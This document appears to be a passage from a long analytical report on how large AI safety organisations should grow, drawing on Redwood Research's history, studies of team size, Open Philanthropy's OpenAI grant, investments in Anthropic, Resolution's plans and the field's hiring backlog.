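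Redwood talked seriously with two senior researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, about joining, and Shlegeris thinks either would have made a larger staff work far better. Greenblatt was less sure, because he suspected that Shlegeris was crediting Perez with skills he only acquired later. Redwood's leaders and their critics agree that it had more junior people than its experienced staff could guide.

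The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grew from at least 8 staff to more than 50 in about two years, a larger proportional increase than Redwood attempted in its first year. It had experienced leaders and a familiar product, policy reports. CSET's growth shows that rapid hiring doesn't always lead to contraction, though headcount doesn't measure the quality of those reports.

The founder who suggested starter packages for new groups in 2023 viewed Redwood more favourably, calling it mostly a success for AI safety funding. He said that on the worst interpretation it had produced many talented researchers, and on the best its research was valuable too. He thought its training programmes had been worth running, and that the failure of some of the plan should not make funders more conservative. He listed Redwood's decision to shrink among the possible reasons funders had already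 become more conservative.

His reading depends on counting people who leave as part of what an organisation produces. Redwood's first training camp gives this some support. About 40 people attended the three-week camp, and Shlegeris thinks that perhaps a majority now work on AI safety, though many would have done so anyway. The critics instead looked at Redwood's published research, which they thought was thin for the money, and at burnout, which they thought had harmed the whole field. The founder, who had just started an organisation himself, said he was biased, and the critics admitted they might have something to gain. Nobody has tracked the former staff closely enough to say which side is right.

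Redwood is weak evidence about organisations of a hundred people because it never had more than about 20, including interns. It does show that inexperienced managers can lose control of quite a small group. A funder could reasonably conclude that a group with such managers should find senior staff before expanding, and should expand more slowly than Redwood planned.

### The cost of coordination

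Five people can usually keep track of one another's work by talking over lunch. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice.

| Staff | Possible pairs | Pairs if they work in teams of up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 138 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |

An organisation that grows from 5 people to 100 has twenty times the staff but almost 500 times as many possible pairs of colleagues. If everyone had to keep up with everyone else, they would have little time for research.

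Few organisations of that size work that way. The last column assumes that people deal with the other members of their own team, and that each team's leader also deals with the other leaders. A hundred people in ten teams of ten form 45 pairs within each team and 45 among the leaders, or 495 in all. An ordinary team member has nine regular contacts, compared with 29 for each person in an undivided organisation of 30. Written plans reduce the burden further, since one document can replace many conversations.

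If each of the ten leaders spends half their time managing, the organisation loses the equivalent of five researchers out of 100. It may also miss ideas that would have passed between teams, or pay two teams to solve the same problem without realising. But these losses grow far more slowly than the number of pairs of colleagues.

Organisations may struggle most at about 20 people, when they have outgrown informal arrangements but their managers are new to the job. The MATS interviews found a strong need for managers at around that size, and Redwood's headcount peaked there. A funder who judged large organisations by the problems of 20-person groups might therefore be too pessimistic about groups of 60.

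Shlegeris and Greenblatt compared two of Redwood's projects. The first took an average of two or three people about four months. The second, a follow-up, took 16 or 17 months, with people joining and leaving along the way. Greenblatt thought many projects slow down because they involve too many people, who end up waiting for one another. He preferred very few people who take responsibility for everything, though he conceded this might not suit a big project.

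Shlegeris thought working in parallel had also helped the first project, because he built a second experiment while Greenblatt was busy with the first. The follow-up was also slow because only one person worked on it full time for some of the time, and because the team began with an experimental set-up that caused trouble for months. The comparison is better evidence for keeping a project's staff stable than for keeping an organisation small, since an organisation of 90 could run thirty projects with three people each.

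### Team size in other sciences

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) measured the effects of team size on a much larger scale, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The study scored each work by how later authors cited it. A work counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing its sources, which suggests that it replaced them. It counts as developing existing ideas if they usually cite it together with its sources.

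Smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work. As teams grew from one member to 50, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, their patents by about 30 and their software by about 50. Differences in subject explained only a small part of this. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference among more original scientists for working alone cannot fully explain it.

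Later work has cast doubt on the finding that small teams disrupt more, especially for comparisons among large teams. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued that disruption scores fall automatically as authors cite more sources, whether or not science becomes less original. In their analysis, the link between team size and disruption was small overall and became positive for teams of eight or more.

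Disruption is also different from usefulness. A safety organisation that carefully checks a known method on newer AI models would score as developing old ideas, but it might prevent an accident. The studies also measure the size of project teams, not of an employer's whole staff. A large institute can publish many papers with three authors each, while 20 authors on one paper may come from 20 different organisations. These studies can help a research director decide how many people to put on a project, but they give a funder very little reason to prefer an organisation of 12 to one of 100.

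Studies of research groups are more relevant to the funder's question. In *Research groups: How big should they be?* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker used data from 398 life sciences group leaders in Britain. Larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its publications. The link between size and citations was extremely weak. They concluded that funders would usually get more research by paying for many small groups, unless a junior researcher cost less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

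Fortin and Currie (2013) found a similar pattern in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, which examined Canadian university researchers in three disciplines. Researchers with more grant money had somewhat more impact, measured by papers and citations, but the link was weak and impact per dollar was lower for those with large grants.

These results support funders who preferred several small groups to one big one, but they apply less well to an independent organisation with a hundred staff. A university research group usually has one leader, who has less time for each member as the group grows, and it can rely on the university for payroll, buildings and legal advice. Ten independent safety groups would each have to arrange those services. Both studies also measured papers and citations, which may miss much of the value of a safety test or of advice to a government.

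The evidence is strongest against putting a hundred people under one founder. An organisation could instead employ ten research leaders with about nine people each, and have them share one set of support staff. It would first have to attract the leaders, and Redwood failed to do that with far fewer posts to fill, as Perez joined Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind.

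## General-purpose labs and small safety organisations

Perez and Shah both chose general-purpose labs over Redwood, and many other safety researchers work at such companies. A donor might conclude that the field doesn't need large independent groups as well. Donors might also fear that the next big safety organisation will turn into another lab, because OpenAI and Anthropic both took money from people who wanted to make AI safe.

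### What separates a lab from a safety organisation

A general-purpose lab sells access to its models and pays its staff from revenue and investment. If sales are growing and investors are keen, it can double its headcount without donations. Safety organisations exist mainly to reduce risk, and most can hire only when a donor agrees to pay. Their best work may earn nothing, because few customers would pay for a demonstration that a popular safety method fails.

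Several kinds of organisation don't fit neatly into either class.

| Case | Main activity | Who pays | Who can stop it growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside a lab | safety research | the company | the company's managers |
| Company selling safety tests or tools | research and products | customers and investors | customers and investors |
| Government institute | testing, research and grants | taxpayers | ministers |
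| Non-profit that trains advanced models | building models and studying their safety | donors, and perhaps customers later | whoever pays for computing |

A lab's safety team has the purpose of a safety organisation, but the company decides how big it will be. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Critics later said the company never delivered it. One observer noted that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 2027 amount. Donors have no say in such decisions, so it makes sense to count the team as part of the lab, however good its research.

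A company that sells safety tests, or tools for interpreting AI models, is a safety organisation if its main purpose is to reduce risk. A better test of its purpose than its legal form is whether it would refuse profitable work that made AI more dangerous, but outsiders may not know until someone offers it such work. A government institute such as the British AI Security Institute (AISI) is easier to classify as a safety organisation, though its growth depends on ministers rather than donors.

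Non-profits that train their own models are the hardest to classify. OpenAI was one in 2017. Its stated mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, but its staff worked mostly on advancing the state of the art, which already made it a general-purpose lab in practice.

### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

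The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed leading researchers. It thought such organisations would decide whether safety research became a respectable career. If transformative AI came within 20 years, the foundation expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

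The foundation also said that it was often reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget. This wasn't a problem with OpenAI, which had plenty of other money, but it was more of a problem with the foundation's other grantees in the field. In 2017, at least, a lab with rich backers could therefore take a large grant more easily than a safety organisation that depended on the foundation.

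Critics objected quickly. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman thought OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If so, he argued, presenting their work as a path to safe superintelligence would draw attention and money away from groups that did study the problem, and make those groups harder to fund in the long run. His premise looks much weaker now that so much safety research consists of experiments on the labs' own models. His funding forecast has not held up either, given what Coefficient Giving now spends, though it may have felt accurate to a founder looking for money in 2023.

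A more common criticism is that OpenAI sped up AI development and left less time to prepare. When asked about the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done several good things and set important precedents.

OpenAI may not have needed the grant. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money paid for it, wrote in a comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* that it was a misunderstanding to think the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He had reviewed the communications, but he was not a neutral judge. By his account, OpenAI's Sam Altman had invited the foundation to take part but wouldn't have minded a refusal. If that is right, the grant did little to accelerate AI, but it also gave the foundation little leverage, because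 OpenAI could manage without the money. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it is hard to show what a single board member changed.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. One commenter thought the real mistake was losing the seat rather than making the grant, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought to keep it. The grant had bought the foundation about four years of influence over a company that might become enormously powerful.

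### The investment in Anthropic

Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic in late 2020 and early 2021. Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that this was before it was obvious such companies would make money. By November 2025 the couple's stake, which they had already moved into a non-profit, was worth about $500 million.

Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes, was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later invested $500 million, according to Fortune (2025), or about three times Resolution's grant. The three men behind much of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2022 had therefore all invested in the same lab.

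Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital without him. His profits also pay for more philanthropy if AI advances quickly, which is when it is most needed. He concedes that the argument is weaker if like-minded investors all reason this way, because their combined investment may make a difference even if no single investment does. A critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz had invested.

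These episodes probably made some donors more cautious. One person who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic said he didn't regret it, although a questioner estimated that the shares had since risen about 350-fold. He found it hard to identify anyone he could trust to do more good than harm with his money, and gave Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse. But he doubted the judgement of the people in charge, a concern that would apply equally to a small organisation.

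Marius Hobbhahn, the founder who proposed the starter packages for new groups, speculated in 2023 that OpenAI's later history might have made funders more conservative. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have cited the OpenAI grant as a reason for keeping any safety organisation small.

### How a safety organisation could become a lab

Suppose a group of researchers wants to study the most capable AI models. The companies that own these models let outsiders use them but not examine them fully, so the group trains its own. Each generation of models costs several times more than the last. Eventually donors can't cover the cost, and the group starts selling access to its models. Customers prefer the best model available, so the group has to keep pace with its rivals, and before long most of its staff are building and selling products.

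Anthropic's history has some of these features. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, Daniela and Dario Amodei said in 2022 that a small, closely aligned group had wanted to make "a focused research bet". Dario thought they needed models near the state of the art to study those models' safety problems, but that they shouldn't race ahead of other companies or add to the hype. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion.

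OpenAI and Anthropic are poor examples of safety organisations that became labs by hiring too many people. OpenAI was already advancing the state of the art when it received the grant, and Anthropic meant to build powerful models from the start. A funder who wanted to avoid helping either company should have asked about its plans for training models. A limit on staff would have been less useful, because both companies were still small when their plans were clear. A dozen engineers who plan to train a large model are much more likely to end up running a lab than a hundred people writing policy reports.

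A large payroll could push a safety organisation into selling a product, since that may be the only quick way to avoid mass redundancies if its main donor leaves.

Hobbhahn thought the danger was real but limited. In 2023 he wrote that an organisation with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the frontier. He wanted funders to choose leaders who had shown they cared about safety for the right reasons, and whose research was not too closely tied to making AI more capable.

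Several grants now exceed $50 million, including those to Redwood, Epoch AI and Resolution. Pirate Wires put Resolution's $160 million at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched. But frontier models have become more expensive since 2023. The table shows how far Hobbhahn's threshold would have risen in three years under different assumptions. The last column uses $1 billion because Resolution said at its launch that it hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and at least ten times as much later if its research went well.

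| Yearly rise in the cost of a near-frontier model | Threshold in 2026 | $160m as a share of it | $1bn as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | 320% | 2,000% |
| Twofold | $400m | 40% | 250% |
| 4.2-fold | $3.7bn | 4% | 27% |

The bottom row assumes that cost rises as fast as the amount of computing, so it overstates the cost if computing gets cheaper. Resolution also can't spend all its money on training. When it launched, it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, who would cost $12 million to $24 million a year at $300,000 each. The present grant is therefore probably too small for Resolution to compete with the labs, but a billion dollars might be enough.

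The amount of money would then no longer protect against the danger, so the funder would have to rely on what the organisation had agreed to do. Resolution has said it currently plans to use its computing for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". A funder that wanted a firmer commitment could make later payments depend on Resolution keeping to that plan, as Coefficient Giving already makes $52 million depend on hiring and computing needs. The funder could probably enforce such a condition more easily than Karnofsky could exert influence at OpenAI, because Resolution has no other funder.

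A safety organisation can also help the labs build stronger models without becoming a lab itself. Hobbhahn conceded that research on AI agents or on the inner workings of models could do this. He suggested that groups consult trusted outsiders about the balance of risks and hold back some results. Resolution plans to publish openly after checking whether its results could be misused. It also plans to automate much of its research, and the same tools might speed up other AI research. The risk of helping the labs in this way depends on the kind of work, and a team of ten could also pose it.

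### Whether the labs make large safety organisations unnecessary

Donors can reasonably question paying for work that a rich company would fund anyway. Suppose a donor spends $9 million a year employing 30 researchers. If a lab would otherwise hire 25 of them to do the same research, the donor adds only five people's work. If the lab would hire those 25 for something else, the donor adds all 30 people's work on a subject that nobody else is funding.

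OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a similar division, arguing that labs are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can pursue independent and conceptual approaches. OpenAI has an obvious interest in being seen as the natural place for expensive research, but it also gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project to support research outside the labs.

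This argument is about which research donors should fund, not how large the organisation should be. Resolution uses much the same reasoning to justify a large one. Its founders believe that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that a researcher who joins a lab to do something different gets drawn into the lab's urgent problems. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, which they think they can do more loudly from outside the labs.

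Resolution's founders expect the labs to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and to share them only with groups that have good security, if at all. That weakens the case for independent work on the latest models, but it matters much less for independent work on mathematical theory.

Oliver Habryka objected to Kidd that growth in the field's headcount is a poor measure of success. If Kidd simply wanted more people in AI safety, Habryka said, they could join Anthropic or DeepMind, which could absorb huge numbers. But he thought the consequences would be quite bad for many of these organisations.

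Kidd replied that a great founder would do more good by starting a new research group or training programme than by joining a lab. He values Anthropic's safety work and would like more people to do it, but he also wants larger non-profits to audit AI systems and advocacy groups to influence the public. He doesn't think it is good for the world that AI companies double or triple in size each year, but since they do, he thinks it is bad that the supply of safety researchers isn't keeping up.

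The labs can't or won't hire everybody, either. Hobbhahn knew of people rejected by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind who he thought should clearly have had jobs in the field. According to interviews by yams and colleagues, the labs' safety teams mostly wanted experienced experimenters with a strong background in machine learning, and almost every post required excellent software skills. This may be one reason for the rejections, since a good theorist might well not meet those requirements.

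Hobbhahn was unconvinced by the worry that independent groups take talent from the labs' safety teams, because the labs have more money, status, computing power and experienced mentors, and can usually hire anyone they really want. In 2017 Coefficient Giving expected labs to matter more than groups devoted to safety, but in its 2026 account of its expansion it said that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects.

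Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about how often founders do harm. Kidd knew of about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety but only two start-ups from the same community that sold training material to the labs. He thought most new organisations could do little damage, with exceptions such as a new frontier AI company. Habryka regarded the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and arguably DeepMind, as the central examples of founders in AI safety.

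Both views could be reasonable, depending on how much harm the labs do. Suppose 150 safety organisations each do one unit of good. If three labs each do 20 units of harm, the total is still a gain of 90, but if each does 100, it is a loss of 150. Kidd's count of organisations therefore doesn't refute Habryka, who thinks a few very harmful ones outweigh the rest. But a funder can judge each organisation separately, turning down the few that plan to build frontier models and paying for the others to grow.

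### A funder with close ties to one lab

Some critics suspect that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has left large-scale safety work to the labs because its outlook resembles that of one of them. One participant in the argument over Kidd's post said that anyone who wanted to build a really large safety organisation depended on Open Philanthropy, and that the funder's dominant outlook was closely related to Anthropic's.

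Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Anthropic's president and married to Karnofsky, who also works there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Coefficient Giving's services for donors would suit newly rich tech workers, so Anthropic staff may become an important source of its funding.

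Such ties could affect headcount outside the labs. A grantmaker who trusted Anthropic to do most of the large experiments might see little need to pay for a second big team, and might also avoid groups whose campaigns would hurt the company. One critic had heard a few people complain that the foundation made it harder to argue publicly for safety policies, out of concern for the effect on Anthropic. Another participant asked for specific cases, without which the complaint is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about policy.

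The foundation's recent grants are hard to explain this way. It made its biggest AI safety grant to Resolution, whose founders publicly reject the labs' approach. This doesn't rule out an influence in earlier years, when Karnofsky was still in charge. Even then, shared views with Anthropic would explain a preference for some kinds of research better than they would explain a dislike of large staffs.

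### Growing on customers and investors

A safety organisation that donors won't fund may be able to sell a product or service. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists six venture-backed AI security companies that started in 2025. One is Theorem, whose founders had received $1 million from a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Theorem could grow without another grant because investors funded it after that first donation.

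Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies for profit, greatly outnumber AI safety donors, so a refusal from one does less damage. Supporters of for-profit safety companies expect customers to provide the discipline that Habryka thought charities lack, and say investors may fund bold experiments that established organisations are reluctant to try.

However, customers notice only the failures that affect them. A tool may work on today's models and fail on much more capable ones, and a customer releasing a product next month may not care. One experienced safety researcher doubted there were many good ideas that investors would fund. He expected people looking for them to come up with plans that sounded attractive but did little for safety.

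Selling to the labs raises the problem of dependence again. Suppose a company employs 40 people to test AI models for dangerous abilities, at a cost of $12 million a year split equally among five labs. If one lab leaves, the company loses $2.4 million a year and perhaps eight jobs. That is safer than relying on a single donor. But the company is judging its own customers, and it may lose a contract if it fails a lab's product. A donor would have much less reason to punish it for finding a fault.

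Investors can cause trouble even if the labs behave well. Most start-ups fail, so investors need the successful ones to become very valuable. A company that employed 40 good evaluators and covered its costs would disappoint its investors, however useful it was to the world, and they might press it to sell training material or general software instead. Hobbhahn advised founders to check that their strategy suits their investors and to be honest about their goals. He also warned that a company with investors would find it harder, though not impossible, to get donations.

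Investors may also want the company to sell itself. Someone who had worked at several start-ups predicted that the labs would become desperate for alignment experts within a few years, which would make selling to a lab the most likely way to earn a return. The prospect of a sale would discourage the company from publishing its discoveries, because a lab would pay more for knowledge that its rivals lacked. A sale would also end the company's independence by making it one of the lab's safety teams.

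A company can register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law consider a public purpose alongside investors' profits. The B Corp label is a private certificate and doesn't impose this duty. Public benefit status helps directors who want to turn down harmful work, but it won't stop a company from becoming a general-purpose lab. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start.

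### Growing with public money

Governments can employ safety researchers without making a profit or winning a donor's approval. AISI was already one of the few bodies in McAleese's count with more than 30 staff. It can also fund others. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, it asked governments, charities and companies to contribute grants, cloud computing or venture capital for alignment start-ups.

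UK AISI lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers, and OpenAI has contributed too, so public programmes still get some money from the labs. They do put a public body between the lab and the researcher, so the researcher doesn't have to please the company to win a grant. A government can still change its priorities after an election, and ministers may dislike a report that embarrasses them or an important industry. Irving was AISI's chief scientist, and he and several members of its alignment team now work at Resolution, where a private foundation pays for their posts.

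## What is lost when safety organisations stay small

Resolution's founders believe that some alignment research needs a much larger organisation than a typical safety non-profit. This is one version of a broader argument for larger organisations. Capable people want to work on AI safety but can't find jobs, and some research needs many people, expensive computing or strong security. Powerful AI may also be only a few years away, so work put off now may never get done. If all of this is right, a funder that keeps a good group small out of caution gives up a lot of useful safety research.

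The shortage of jobs isn't by itself a reason to favour large organisations, because twenty new groups of five would employ as many people as one group of a hundred. The case for large organisations depends on research that small groups can't do, or can do only at much greater expense.

### The backlog of capable people

In 2023 Hobbhahn guessed that AI safety had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure roughly counted people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, and the higher one added those who might need up to six months and decent mentoring.

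He had recently founded Apollo Research and thought the applicants from its first hiring round could staff a handful of new groups. He had also seen training programmes reject people who could probably have contributed, and knew of MATS graduates who couldn't find full-time work. He said the range was based on intuition rather than a solid method, and hoped somebody else would do the estimate properly. He wanted people to start more organisations because he doubted that the existing ones could grow fast enough. In normal circumstances, he thought, most people would do better to join an established organisation and help it expand.

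*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and researchers have published about hiring, puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. There seems to be no better estimate. That is about twice the 1,100 staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, the 2026 fellows would need 1,600 to 2,000 posts, while the technical organisations, growing at McAleese's 21 per cent a year, would add about 130.

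The gap is smaller than those figures suggest. Some people complete more than one fellowship, some are students who will return to their degrees, and some will find safety work in places McAleese missed. Most programmes also probably don't place people as well as MATS does, according to the review. Even so, if existing organisations keep growing at their recent rate, it is hard to see how they could employ most of this year's fellows.

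Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applications, according to the same author's unpublished research. An applicant's chance of getting a place somewhere is higher, because people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places, every programme accepts 3 per cent of its applications, but 300 of the 1,000 people could get a place.

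Accounts also differ somewhat on what limits the number of fellowship places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes far more applicants than organisations can accept, but the hiring review found that many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. Both can be true if programmes would rather leave places empty than lower their standards. Whether that is the right choice depends on how well they can judge applicants. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately, and staff who face thousands of applications can't spend long on each. The review's author had been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from a few people, including Kidd, so the review may reflect their blind spots.

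### Rejected juniors and empty senior posts

A field can turn away hundreds of junior people while its organisations fail to fill senior posts. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and found that technical organisations lacked people who could supervise. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, even when there is money to hire more, so organisations looked for people who needed almost no supervision. They placed most weight on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, which newcomers don't have.

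Suppose the group of twelve that wants to employ forty has three senior researchers who each supervise three juniors. At that ratio, forty staff would need ten seniors, so the group must find seven more. If it can find only two, it can properly supervise a staff of twenty, and 20 of the 28 new posts should stay empty however much money the funder provides. A grantmaker who trims such a request may be responding to the shortage of supervisors, which is a better reason than a general fear of size. But she would do more good by helping the group recruit the missing seniors.

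Research managers guide other people's projects and need not be outstanding researchers themselves, but the hiring review names them as some of the hardest people to find. MATS has launched a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious programme of their own (MATS, 2026). This may produce more people who can lead. Several organisations told the MATS interviewer that a three-month fellowship is too short to show whether somebody can work independently.

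Hobbhahn thought the field could also produce senior researchers by letting people try. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could run a programme for three to ten people. They might begin by repeating or extending other people's work and develop their own ideas after a year or so. If he was right, large organisations will find their future research leaders in small ones, which gives funders who eventually want groups of a hundred a reason to fund groups of five now.

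Large organisations can also make the shortage worse. Resolution expects to compete with other new groups for experienced founders and researchers, and doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for juniors, and would welcome ideas for postdoc-like positions elsewhere. If Resolution recruits 30 researchers from other safety organisations, the field's headcount doesn't rise until those organisations replace them. Resolution's grant, the largest for growth so far, may therefore do little to reduce the backlog that people cite in favour of growth.

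The MATS interviews produced impressions rather than counts, and MATS, as a training programme, has an interest in showing that the field needs better training. But it gains nothing obvious from reporting that employers struggle to absorb its juniors. Teams also stay small for reasons other than funders' reluctance. The interviews found some large, established organisations that had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal rules on headcount.

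### Growth rates

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd compared growth in the number of deployed safety researchers, about 25% a year, with two- to threefold annual growth at the leading AI companies. At those rates, the number of researchers would about double in three years, while the companies would become 8 to 27 times as large. A starting ratio of one safety researcher for every ten company employees would fall to one for every 41 to 138.

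If Kidd's rates are right and continue, the comparison shows that safety work has been shrinking relative to the industry. It is much weaker evidence that there are too few safety researchers, because many of a company's new employees sell products or keep them running, and a safety method that works on one model might work on many others without a larger team. Habryka objected that safety isn't a race of this kind. Kidd answered that he meant a race to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an AI system safely, at every stage of development.

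The comparison also doesn't show that funders caused the difference, because the companies could grow without donations. An eightfold increase in the 600 technical staff counted in 2025 would bring the total to 4,800, and employing them at $300,000 each would cost $1.44 billion a year. That is more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and no philanthropist was spending at that rate when the labs began to expand.

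Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. That requires growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year, which is slower than the companies have managed. At 25 per cent, the field would grow sixfold in that time. His figures for MATS are more useful evidence of a bottleneck. Mentor applications were rising 1.5-fold a year, and applications from would-be participants were rising faster, while the number of researchers at work rose only 1.25-fold a year.

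Delaying growth loses a larger share of a group's potential staff time when little time is left. Suppose the group of twelve needs two years to reach forty, hiring at a steady rate. If powerful AI is four years away and the group starts now, it gets 132 years of staff time before then. If its funder makes it wait two years, it gets 76, a loss of 42 per cent. With ten years left, the same wait means a loss of 15 per cent. These figures overstate the loss for a group that can't yet supervise newcomers, because they count every year of staff time as equally useful. They are most relevant to a group that has senior people ready to start and is waiting only because its funder prefers to see another year's results.

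### One organisation of 100 or ten of 10

The table compares two ways to employ 100 people at $300,000 each. It assumes that every organisation needs a head of operations, and that each one handling AI models a lab won't release publicly also needs security costing $2 million a year. The security cost is invented, and so are the odds behind the last row, which the text below explains.

| | One organisation of 100 | Ten organisations of 10 |
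|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget of each organisation | $30m | $3m |
| Heads of operations needed | 1 | 10 |
| Total yearly cost of security | $2m (7% of budget) | $20m (67% of budget) |
| Chance that at least one of ten approaches works | 45% | 65% |

One large organisation needs far fewer senior administrators than ten small groups do, and these people are in short supply. Organisations usually want a head of operations with both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Leaving the post empty can prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers. The small groups could avoid some of this problem by paying another charity to handle their payroll, contracts and accounts. Hobbhahn had feared that operations would hold Apollo back, and was relieved to find capable candidates and plenty of outside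 help.

Security is harder to share, since a lab that lends out a restricted model has to trust everyone with access to it. A group of ten would struggle to spend two thirds of its budget on security. But most small groups don't need restricted models, so few donors would pay the $20 million cost in the table.

Expensive computing raises the same problem in a milder form. A $5 million experiment costs more than a ten-person group's yearly budget, while an organisation of 100 could pay for it by postponing other work. Donors could instead buy a cluster for ten groups to share, or give one group a special grant for the experiment. Resolution's founders expect to raise large sums for computing more easily as one organisation than as several small ones, but this is a prediction about donors and little evidence of how the research has to be organised. The advantage would shrink if donors were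 willing to coordinate.

The more interesting argument for a large organisation is that it can bring together researchers whose work fills gaps in each other's. Timaeus, one of the groups behind Resolution, studies learning theory, the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Its work may show when during training an intervention would change a model's behaviour most, but not what behaviour to aim for. Several of Resolution's other founders work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is of little use if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, and learning theory might show whether it does.

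Resolution's founders want researchers in one building because separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, or six times in three years. Researchers who eat lunch together could exchange ideas hundreds of times in that period, although those at different organisations can also share an office, as many in Berkeley do.

Ten small groups have an advantage over one large organisation if they make their judgements independently. Suppose ten approaches to alignment each have a one-in-ten chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Now suppose one organisation runs all ten, and its leaders choose them based on one assumption that has an even chance of being wrong. If the assumption is right, each approach has a one-in-five chance of working, and if it is wrong, none can work. Each approach still has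 a one-in-ten chance overall, but the probability that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45 per cent.

Resolution hopes to avoid this by giving a handful of research directors wide freedom over their own areas, including whom they hire and how their teams work. But they all report to Irving, and the founders concede that the pull towards uniformity they dislike at the labs could also affect Resolution. Ten separate groups don't guarantee variety either. They could just as easily share a mistaken assumption if one grantmaker chose them all because their plans matched her own views.

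A large organisation can better survive the failure of a single project, because it can close one team and move the staff to another. When a small group's only idea fails, the group may have to close and its members look for jobs. But bad leadership is worse in a large organisation, because it can damage ten teams at once.

Funders have also kept backing many separate efforts, including those in the British government's Alignment Project. OpenAI, one of the project's donors, argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* reports, citing the New York Times, that the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley has enormous influence in the AI safety movement despite having only eight employees. Resolution's founders in effect argue that no theory group has yet changed how companies train their most advanced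 models, and that doing so within two or three years would take more engineers than small non-profits can manage. That seems plausible for putting theory into practice, though eight people may be enough to develop the theory.

### New lines of research

Some people would rather have founders open neglected lines of research than add staff to established ones. The MATS interviews partly support this view. Organisations still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly for existing research programmes, but the study concludes that the field might gain more from producing people who can define new ones. In the argument over Kidd's post, one commenter warned that people recruited to multiply a field's efforts tend to drift from the hard problems to easier, useless ones, and thought MATS had drifted this way.

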